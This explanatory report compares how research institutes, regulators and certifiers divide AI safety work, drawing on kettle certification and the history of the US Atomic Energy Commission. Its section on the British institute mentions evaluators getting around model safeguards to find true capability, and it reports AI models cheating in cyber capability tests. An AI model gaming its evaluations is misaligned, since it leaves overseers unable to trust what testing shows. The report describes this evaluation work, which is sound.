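# Dividing AI safety work between research institutes, policy bodies and consumer certification

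## The three functions and who performs them today

Making artificial intelligence safe for the public takes research, policy and certification. Research examines what AI systems do, policy sets what a society will accept from them, and certification checks that a product or the company behind it meets a stated requirement. Most institutions doing this work for advanced AI are young. Britain opened its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Office could not fine a model developer until August 2026. Names, host departments and legal powers are still changing, so even a year-old description can be out of date.

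### Three questions

Researchers find out what a system does, policymakers decide what is acceptable, and certifiers check whether a particular product complies. In 2025, for example, the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5 model before its release and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. OpenAI fixed them before releasing the model.

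The finding came from research. Deciding how much residual help with weapons a company may leave in a product that millions of people use is a matter of policy, because it requires weighing danger against usefulness, and testing can't determine how much danger is acceptable. Checking whether the version on sale some months later still had the fixes is a matter of compliance. Nobody could have done that formally, because Britain had no binding requirement to check the model against.

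Research institutes study and test AI systems but have no power to permit or forbid them. Many governments call theirs an AI safety institute or AI security institute. Their main tool is the evaluation, a test or study of what a system can do or tends to do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, lists what evaluators look for: abilities that would help an attacker, effects on society such as manipulation or bias, the strength of a system's safeguards, and tendencies that could lead to loss of human control. It also says that evaluations may miss the limits of a system's abilities and that the institute does not aim to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'".

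Policy bodies, such as legislatures and regulators with the power to fine, decide what is acceptable, write or adopt rules, or enforce them. Standards committees also write requirements, but they differ from policy bodies in being badly placed to choose the goals. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), produced by a panel of academics, auditors and technology companies, found that some early AI standards left "responsible" AI undefined, while others defined it in detail that did not necessarily match what governments or the public wanted. The group concluded that governments have to set the objectives through legitimate public processes, and that certifiers otherwise "won't know what they are looking for".

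Under the working group's definition of certification, which is close to the ordinary industrial one, an independent body attests that an organisation or its staff, systems or products meet specified requirements, usually by issuing a mark or label.

One organisation can perform several of these functions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes when contrasting cars with AI.

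### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Discussions of AI use these four words loosely, and an electric kettle sold in Britain is a good way to pull them apart.

The law on kettles requires electrical equipment to be safe and leaves most of the engineering to a standard, a published specification that different parties can apply alike. The kettle standard, part of the IEC 60335 series, covers things such as how hot the handle may get and what must happen when the kettle boils dry. Committees of engineers write it under the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in Geneva, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes the British version.

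Before anyone could write a safety standard for kettles, somebody had to learn how kettles hurt people. A laboratory that runs kettles until they fail, and records how, is doing **evaluation**, which needs no pass mark. Once the standard sets a limit and a method of measurement, the laboratory can run a compliance test, which involves much the same measurement but ends in a pass or a fail.

A sample that passes testing is weak evidence that the ten-thousandth kettle would pass too. So an auditor visits the factory and compares the production line, the records and the complaints file with what the manufacturer says it does. An **audit** is an independent examination of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria.

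The next step is **certification**. A firm such as BSI or Intertek reviews the test report and the audit, then states in writing that the kettle meets the standard and licenses the maker to print a mark on it. In **accreditation**, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) examines the laboratory and the certifier rather than the kettle, and officially recognises them as competent and impartial.

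If the kettles start catching fire, the manufacturer normally recalls them, and a public authority on the policy side (local trading standards officers or the national Office for Product Safety and Standards) can order it to. The certifier can withdraw its certificate, which may ruin sales, but it cannot order a recall.

Under British law, a kettle manufacturer may test its own product and declare conformity on its own responsibility, without an outside certificate. Many manufacturers buy certification anyway because retailers want it. "Conformity assessment" is the umbrella term for testing, inspection, audit and certification against a standard, whether compulsory or voluntary.

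For AI, several of these roles are only partly filled. Companies can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, but the certificate covers the organisation's processes and gives a buyer little information about how a particular model behaves. Many of the groups called AI auditors mostly do evaluation, because there is often no agreed pass mark to audit against. Experts sometimes use the terms loosely too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that UKAS could "certify" firms that evaluate AI models, which would be called accreditation if the firms tested kettles.

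### The bodies as of December 2026

The table gives each body's current name. The second column classifies the bodies by the three functions and adds a category for writing standards, which provide the requirements and test methods that certifiers apply.

| Body | Function | Legal power over AI companies | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Research | None; companies grant access voluntarily | UK government, £66 million a year |
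| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently CAISI | Research; guidance and help with voluntary standards | None; works by voluntary agreement | US government, $10 million a year |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) | Research: shared evaluation methods | None | Member governments |
| EU AI Office | Policy, chiefly enforcement; research, through model evaluation | Can demand documents and model access, order corrections, restrict sales and fine | EU budget |
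| ISO and IEC | International standards | None, unless a law or contract adopts a standard | Members' dues and sales of standards |
| CEN and CENELEC | European standards, including those meant to support the EU AI Act | None directly; following a standard that the EU has officially listed creates a presumption of compliance | Members' dues and European public funds |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Research: summaries of existing evidence | None | United Nations |
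| Private evaluators, auditors and certifiers | Research, audit or certification, depending on the firm | None beyond their contracts, unless a law gives their reports legal effect | Fees, often from the company under examination; philanthropy |

In July 2026, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* broke up the department that had founded the AI Security Institute and made the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, responsible for the institute, AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI. The £66 million figure comes from the institute, which also reports having more than 100 technical staff.

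The institute's access to unreleased models depends on goodwill. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Britain's AI minister appealed to developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and promised to legislate where necessary.

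In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a clause that the government tabled in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, though the institute would not necessarily be the body to use these powers.

Most writing still calls the American centre CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although it took a new name after the Trump administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover models before and after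 release.

ABC News found that by November the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and had about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials also said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

Both institutes belong to the international network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. In July, after a meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice guide, which no company has to follow.

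The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body in the table that can compel developers to act. Its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese report on the change, lists these powers by article of the EU AI Act. The office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

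The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its capacity is limited relative to its powers; the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, handle most enforcement of the Act for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or inside medical devices. The rules for these systems rely more on standards and conformity assessment than any other part of the Act, and they are behind schedule. Gao reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2027 and those for AI inside already regulated products from August 2028. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified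 the Commission of the contact point that the Act requires.

The private row covers very different organisations. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tests whether models can act and copy themselves autonomously, and Apollo Research in London looks for deceptive behaviour. Large certification companies came to AI from the older business of certifying products and management systems. Some US state laws add another category called the independent verification organisation, which is an AI auditor that a government has designated as qualified.

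Government institutes test many of the leading AI models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far when it says that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. The claim seems about right for the private market.

### Bodies that already hold more than one function

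The AI Office is the clearest case. It can evaluate a model, decide that the developer has broken the law and set the fine. It also works on innovation, and at a meeting in November it briefed the Act's advisory forum on both this work and its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

CAISSI combines functions but has no power to compel. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as evaluating models for dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons, helping industry write voluntary standards, and representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy among the centre's focus areas. The centre also writes guidance on method, and a draft on measuring the extra help that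 AI gives a user is open for comment until February 2027. According to NIST, an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, brings the centre's evaluations into procurement. This moves its work closer to the third question, whether a given product is fit for a given buyer.

The British institute is closer to a pure research body, though it also awards grants and advises developers on fixing the problems it finds. Its new host, the Cabinet Office, combines more functions, since it is responsible for both testing AI and adopting it across the civil service. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute also help set the requirements that British evaluation firms must meet, and they acknowledge that this would take a deliberate political decision.

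ISO and IEC write standards and leave certification to others. Some of their national members do both. BSI, for example, adopts the kettle standard for Britain and also sells certification against standards.

The AI Office is unusual in having both evaluation and enforcement powers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer, meaning one whose models are at or near the highest capability of the time. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

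## Deciding which functions to separate

The EU AI Office combines testing with enforcement, while most evaluation bodies have a narrower remit, and neither arrangement is obviously wrong. Separate bodies can check one another, but they need more staff and lose time passing work between them. A combined body can move faster, but outsiders have less reason to believe it when it reports that its own rules are working. The nuclear industry has a long record of both arrangements, because the United States tried a combined body for twenty years and then split it.

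### The case for separate bodies

People are poor judges of their own work. If an institute advises a developer on repairing a safeguard and then certifies the repaired model, the institute is partly responsible if the safeguard later fails, so its staff have a reason not to look for failures. A regulator has the same conflict of interest when it studies whether its own rule was strict enough.

Officials responsible for an industry's growth face a different conflict. They can see how a delay hurts the industry, but they can only estimate the accidents it might prevent. Dependence on the companies being examined has a similar effect, even when it isn't financial. The British AI Security Institute relies on developers' goodwill, so if it judges one model harshly, it could lose access to the next.

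Scientists also lose trust when they seem to take political decisions. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, wrote that an international panel of AI experts would need a "clear buffer" from policymakers, who act on the political and economic interests of their states. They suggested that the panel aim, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive".

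Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws a more general rule from organisational theory, that institutions should separate functions that need different standards of judgement or create conflicting incentives, while keeping them coordinated. Törnberg is writing about institutions whose members are AI agents, so the rule applies here only by analogy. The paper gives the example of scientific journals, which have traditionally decided both whether a finding is sound and whether it deserves attention, and sound but unexciting work such as replication has struggled to get published. A body that both measures a danger from AI and decides how much of it to tolerate may likewise let one judgement influence the other.

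### The case for one body

Few people can do this work. Ho and colleagues described safety talent as "very scarce" in the AI community, and Chatham House, a London think tank, has noted that researchers may avoid public bodies that have less access to the best systems than companies do. Spreading a small number of experts over several institutions could leave them all weak.

A second body would also have to secure its own access to models, which is hard to get and easily lost, as the British institute found in September. Developers have a fair reason to limit the number of testers. Chatham House points out that some tests may require the ability to copy a model, which could let it spread before anyone has tested it adequately.

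Rules for AI need new research far more often than rules for kettles do. A threshold for a dangerous capability depends on tests that researchers keep revising, and rule-writers who work apart from them will tend to learn late that a test no longer measures anything useful. Handing over a finding also takes time, because researchers have to write it up and officials who did not do the work have to understand it before anyone drafts a requirement. Ho and colleagues expected international standard-setting to be slow enough that the standard-setter might need to partner with faster expert bodies.

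### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and left the commission to continue the weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these three jobs were in many ways inseparable but proved incompatible inside one agency. Both were historians at the agency that later took over the safety work, so they had no obvious reason to favour the earlier arrangement.

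The commissioners did care about safety, if only because an accident could destroy the industry, but they also feared that regulation would stifle it. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could end nuclear power before it was established.

A reactor near Detroit brought the two aims into conflict. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more complex design than the familiar water-cooled reactors, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. In June, with the application still under review, a congressman attacked the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, over private industry's slow progress. Strauss replied that the company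 would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there.

The AEC offered the experts' report to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the construction permit, inserting the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before satisfying themselves about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

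The reactor ran at low power for several years. After it reached full power, a fault in its sodium coolant circulation melted two fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. That outcome doesn't settle who was right about the risk in 1956. The commissioners' reasons for overriding their experts are more useful to know. Walker and Wellock argue that safety questions were largely matters of judgement, and that AEC officials found it easier to assume science would resolve them than to assume companies would build reactors.

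The oversight committee considered a split immediately. Its staff studied the idea and advised against it, chiefly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Congress chose milder reforms in 1957. It established the advisory committee in law, made the committee's reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three measures but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it badly wanted, which insured reactor owners.

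The AEC then tried to separate promotion from safety internally. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff a director who reported directly to the commissioners, and two years later the staff moved from the headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda. The commissioners kept final authority over both functions.

By the end of the 1960s, hardly anyone was satisfied with the AEC. Applications had surged, and the licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while the staff had grown by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, which angered the utilities. Critics attacked the AEC over warm-water discharges, emergency cooling systems and radioactive waste.

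The dispute over radiation shows how far trust had fallen. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if the whole population received it. Most specialists sided with the AEC. In 1971 the AEC still proposed cutting the permissible releases from nuclear plants about a hundredfold, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. After hearing a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate one of these critics, a student said that the expert "sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government." The Vietnam War had damaged trust in government generally, but the AEC's double role also made every reassurance easier to dismiss.

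By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Critics compared the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both, to a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon, responding to the energy crisis, wanted an agency that would focus on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*. The NRC took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over promotion.

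Congress put research and regulation in the same agency when it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. It made the office's director responsible for recommending the research that the commission needed for licensing and related work.

### What the split fixed and what it left alone

The split gave the safety regulator the final say. Walker and Wellock write that the NRC's judgements could not be overridden by developmental priorities as easily as the judgements of the AEC's regulatory staff, and that the law now focused the agency clearly on safety. NRC officials could still be wrong or timid, but they no longer worked in the same agency as people with a reactor programme to protect.

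The old habits took longer to change. On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and human errors caused about half of a reactor's core to melt at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated both the accident and the regulator. Longstreth and colleagues quote its finding that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in key offices below the top.

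GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a 1980 review by Congress's auditors, reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time but had not considered most of them important. The NRC already had both the knowledge and the authority to act on it, which weakens the case for combining functions to fix slow hand-overs.

Independence didn't determine how strict the regulator would be, either. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, and over the following decade it was criticized as both too strict and too lenient. Consultants working for the utilities reported in 1994 that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41% of the plant employees they surveyed described retribution for refusing NRC requests. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, concluded that the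 NRC had given way to the industry for nearly twenty years and left serious safety problems unresolved. Both reports came from parties to the dispute, but Congress's auditors, who weren't, also found in 1997 that the agency was tolerating declining performance at some plants.

Both complaints could be true, since an agency can be fussy about paperwork and lenient about serious defects. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. Two years later the agency introduced an inspection system that graded problems by their importance to safety, and both the industry and a prominent former critic praised the system. The NRC became a better regulator without gaining or losing any functions.

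Politicians can also give a regulator back the role of promoting its industry. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, and the new mission statement includes "enabling" the technology's safe use. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the commission of "throttling nuclear power development" over remote risks and ordered a wholesale revision of its rules. His administration has since fired a commissioner. It has also pressed ahead with demonstrating new reactors at Energy Department and Pentagon sites before NRC review, though a commercial version would still have to meet the NRC's criteria.

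The charge of over-caution has some merit, because a regulator with only a safety mandate takes the blame for accidents and gets little credit when a power station opens on time. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation wants more energy innovation, accept that the NRC should work faster, but they warn that sweeping changes could make nuclear power lose the public confidence it needs.

The history of nuclear regulation therefore supports separating promotion from regulation, but gives little reason to bar a regulator from doing research. That suggests the EU AI Office's work on innovation is more concerning than having its evaluators and enforcers in the same office.

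### Proposals for AI

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects case studies on bodies in aviation, nuclear power, climate science and finance. It concludes that asking which functions AI needs is more useful than starting from an existing institution and asking whether to copy it, as many proposals do. Microsoft would be subject to any resulting arrangements, but the advice seems sound, and Ho and colleagues had already taken this approach.

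"International Institutions for Advanced AI", a 2023 paper by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists eight functions that might be needed internationally. It groups them into four possible institutions, each combining functions that support one another and have a precedent.

| Proposed institution | Functions | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Building expert consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Political pressure; little existing research |
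| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Setting safety standards; helping states apply them; possibly monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing advanced AI; distributing access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading technology that others could misuse |
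| AI Safety Project | Conducting technical safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

Research is split between two bodies because the tasks differ. The Commission would summarise evidence for governments and needs protection from politics, whereas the Safety Project would do engineering and needs computers and models. The rule-making functions stay together because they build on one another. A common standard saves each country from having to write its own, and technical help allows more countries to meet it. Monitoring becomes necessary once states have reasons to undercut each other. One institution handles both development and distribution, partly because it could offer countries access to its technology as a reward for accepting the rules.

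The Governance Organization would both write rules and check compliance, which Ho and colleagues define to include audits and certificates. These roles conflict only mildly if the organisation examines governments, as ICAO does when it monitors whether states have adopted good aviation rules. They would conflict more if it certified individual models against its own standards. Ho and colleagues leave open whether another grouping of functions would work better.

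The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argued in 2023 that research and regulation should be joined much more closely, because "regulation is research; research is regulation". It reasoned that nobody can yet reduce AI models to settled scientific laws, and that researchers keep finding new capabilities in models already in use. It proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, that would test advanced models and develop ways to control them while also devising approaches to regulation. Sentinel would be the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually of an international one.

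Companies might pledge to give Sentinel their code, or the law might eventually require it if enough countries joined. Member governments could also require a Sentinel evaluation before buying any model above a certain capability. Under the proposal, Sentinel would need a technical leader, freedom to hire, tight security and a budget large enough to work at the frontier. For comparison, the proposal cited DeepMind's spending of roughly £1 billion a year. According to the proposal, having no laboratory would be better than having an underfunded one.

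Sentinel is the strongest case for combining these functions, and it would turn research findings into rules faster. Its weakness is that the same organisation would invent the tests, shape the rules and, within about five years, become the international regulator. Few outsiders would have the access to show that one of its tests was bad. The institute that Britain opened later in 2023 resembles the research half of the plan but has no route to regulatory power.

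People also disagree about which half to build first. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want countries to pool money for a research centre, as European states did for physics in 1954. Critics argued in 2026 that the idea is a distraction, because AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They also complained that the name covers incompatible projects. The Simon Institute counted 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used it, ranging from an international safety institute to a joint effort to build frontier models.

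The critics expect that a new public laboratory that built models would run two or three generations behind the companies and change nobody's incentives. They think merging the leading companies' work during a pause in development would do more for safety, but they consider that unrealistic. They want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create a body like the IAEA to verify compliance. They concede that someone who rejects their premise about enforcement might reach a different conclusion.

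Chatham House has set out the supporters' case for a CERN for AI. Such a centre might be able to broker access to companies' models and compare them in ways that no single laboratory could. It could also supply public goods that profit-seeking firms tend to neglect, such as reliability tests, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias. Its intergovernmental status would protect it from political pressure, and public funding would protect it from the profit motive. Chatham House also lists the hurdles, including cost, delay, reliance on companies for information and the risk that those companies come to dominate the centre. It expects the centre to complement regulation and certification rather than replace them.

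Whether enforcement is the bottleneck seems to depend on the place. In Britain it seems to be, because the institute has plenty of researchers but no power over developers. The EU has that power but few people to evaluate models. Inspectors also need an accepted way to measure whether a developer has crossed a red line, and somebody has to do the research to develop one.

The IAEA is an imperfect model for the critics' plan. It opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the critics cite it as a case where the agreement came before the institution. Its statute also charges it with both spreading peaceful nuclear technology and carrying out inspections, which is close to the combination of roles that Congress separated in 1974.

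Separating functions and deciding how many international bodies should share an issue are different questions with overlapping trade-offs. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared centralised and fragmented arrangements in trade, the environment and other fields. A central body has more political weight, avoids duplicated work and is cheaper for small countries and campaign groups to take part in, but it is slow to set up and can be brittle afterwards. Nineteen countries needed 8 months to agree tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months in the trade round that began in 1986.

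Powerful interests can capture either arrangement. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, but only powerful actors can afford to send people to every meeting of a scattered system. Fragmentation can also produce conflicting policies. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial but that a badly designed one may be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would be hard to replace. They mention expiry dates, periodic renegotiation and expansion in modules as ways to keep an institution adaptable. The same precautions would suit a national body that combines functions while experts are scarce.

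### Four questions for any two functions

A designer deciding whether one body should hold two functions can ask:

1. Self-review: would the body have to judge its own earlier work?
2. Money: would its income, or something else it needs such as access or political support, depend on the companies it judges or on their commercial success?
3. Shared expertise: do both functions need the same scarce people or the same access to models?
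4. Speed: would a hand-over between two bodies take so long that the finding or rule went out of date?

Answering yes to the questions about self-review or money favours separating the functions, while answering yes to those about shared expertise or speed favours combining them. When the answers conflict, two bodies can share staff or facilities, or one body can hold both functions with an internal barrier between them. The AEC's barrier was weak because the same commissioners oversaw both sides. A duty to publish expert findings, like the one Congress imposed in 1957, at least lets outsiders see when decision-makers have overruled their experts.

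Research and rule-making should be close together because they draw on the same experts, and delays between them are harmful when models change every few months. Funding causes few problems if taxpayers fund both and neither has a duty to promote the industry. The main danger is self-review, since researchers employed by a regulator may hesitate to report that its rule is too weak. This does not always happen. The US Atomic Energy Commission's hearings on emergency reactor cooling, which began in early 1972 and took up 135 days, exposed divisions among its own experts over criteria it had issued the year before.

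A policy body should therefore have its own researchers, as the NRC does, and researchers outside it should be free to publish results that contradict theirs. A country without enough experts for both could employ them in an independent institute and lend some to the regulator, as long as the regulator cannot edit what the institute publishes. Even a single body should estimate a risk separately from deciding whether to accept it.

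Separate bodies should usually write the rules and certify products. When a certified product fails, either the rule or the certificate was at fault, so a body responsible for both has a reason to play down the failure in either case. If it charges for certificates, it also earns more by writing rules that require them. The two jobs need only partly the same expertise, since writing a rule takes a few people who understand the hazard, while checking thousands of products takes many people who can apply a method consistently. Combining the jobs would save little time, because a published rule reaches every certifier on the same day.

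Technologies too new to have general rules are an exception. The AEC judged early reactors case by case because it could not yet write universal standards, and the NRC still writes the rules and licenses the plants. Frontier models are similarly few and unfamiliar. If a government decides to require permission before their release, the policy body will probably have to grant it, at least at first. Outside certifiers could still check the far larger number of ordinary products that companies build on those models. A licensing body should also avoid depending on its applicants for funding. The NRC charges reactor developers by the hour, and Longstreth and colleagues recommend funding the agency from general appropriations instead, mainly to make licensing cheaper.

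Research and certification are the hardest functions to separate, because both involve testing models and need the same skills and access. But combining them creates a serious self-review problem. An institute that has certified a model has something to lose if its own researchers find a flaw in it, and looking for unexpected flaws is the main reason to have an institute. Certification also brings in paying customers, whose fees create the same pressure that auditors have faced in other industries.

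Researchers and certifiers would save less time by sharing a laboratory than it seems, because they need different things from a test. Researchers want to change a test as soon as they find a better one, and they may keep some tests secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them. A certifier has to keep a test unchanged long enough to treat companies alike, and has to tell them what the requirement is.

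Separate organisations are the better default for research and certification, with the institute sharing its test methods and the certifiers reporting the failures they see. Where no competent certifier exists yet, an institute could run the tests and publish the measurements while another body decides whether the product passes.

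## Setting up the research institute

Anyone founding an institute to study and test AI systems has to decide what it is for, who will host and fund it, how it will get access to models, how it will keep its work secure and what it will publish. The British AI Security Institute has faced all these decisions since 2023. It has become a respected tester, but in 2026 it had problems with access to models and with the safety of its own experiments.

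### Mandate

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded the institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That aim suits a body without legal powers, because it can succeed as long as ministers learn of a danger in time to act.

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), which changed its name a year later, gave itself three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with governments, companies, academics and the public. It called itself "not a regulator" and described its testing as a secondary check. It gives developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy and takes no responsibility for their release decisions.

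That October, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave a reason for not certifying anything: the science was too new to support confident assurances that a system is safe. Better tests could eventually remove that objection, but researchers would still have a conflict of interest when looking for flaws in a model they had already certified.

The institute can't test every model, so it chooses those most likely to be dangerous, judging partly by the computing power used to train them and how widely available they will be. Its tests for abilities that would help an attacker concentrate on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

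The cheapest tests are automated. A model answers a large set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. In agent tests, evaluators give the model software tools and a long task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. The most expensive method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

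In all of these, the evaluators try to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, adding tools, training it further or getting around its safeguards. Otherwise they might underestimate what a dangerous model can do and judge it harmless.

In 2024 the institute was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Worrying results led to another one to two weeks of partly manual work, and a large jump in ability led to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which could take several weeks. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch leaves too little time for the most informative tests. The institute also tests models after release to see how they perform in use and to set a baseline for judging new ones.

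These measurements are still fragile. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The researchers also found that raising the usual limit on computing power during a test changes how capable a model appears, so a low limit can make a model look less capable than it is.

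Even so, the results can be useful to a government. The institute found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long the country has to prepare before an ability becomes available to everyone.

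### Host and budget

The British institute began inside a ministry and now sits under the Cabinet Office. A host in central government can give evaluators the secret information about real attackers that they need to judge whether a model would help an attacker. It can also get around hiring rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays.

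The disadvantage is that ministers can reorganise the institute or put pressure on it. The Cabinet Office also wants the civil service to use more AI, so it may not welcome a report that a popular model is unsafe.

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute wanted research and regulation in one laboratory. Its later report, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, instead proposes an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. The body would have no regulatory role, because becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted expert. The government at one point promised to establish Britain's AI safety institute in law, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs,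 found in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

An arm's-length body with its own statute seems the better permanent arrangement, provided it keeps its links to the security services. The statute could fix the director's term and protect the right to publish. Starting inside a ministry is still reasonable, because passing a law takes years and there are already models to test.

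An international host could pool scarce experts and spare developers from dealing with a dozen national testers. But it would have more difficulty getting secret intelligence, and its members would have to agree on who may see which information.

The institute had two dozen researchers in early 2024. It now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. It also leads the Alignment Project, a coalition that funds outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million.

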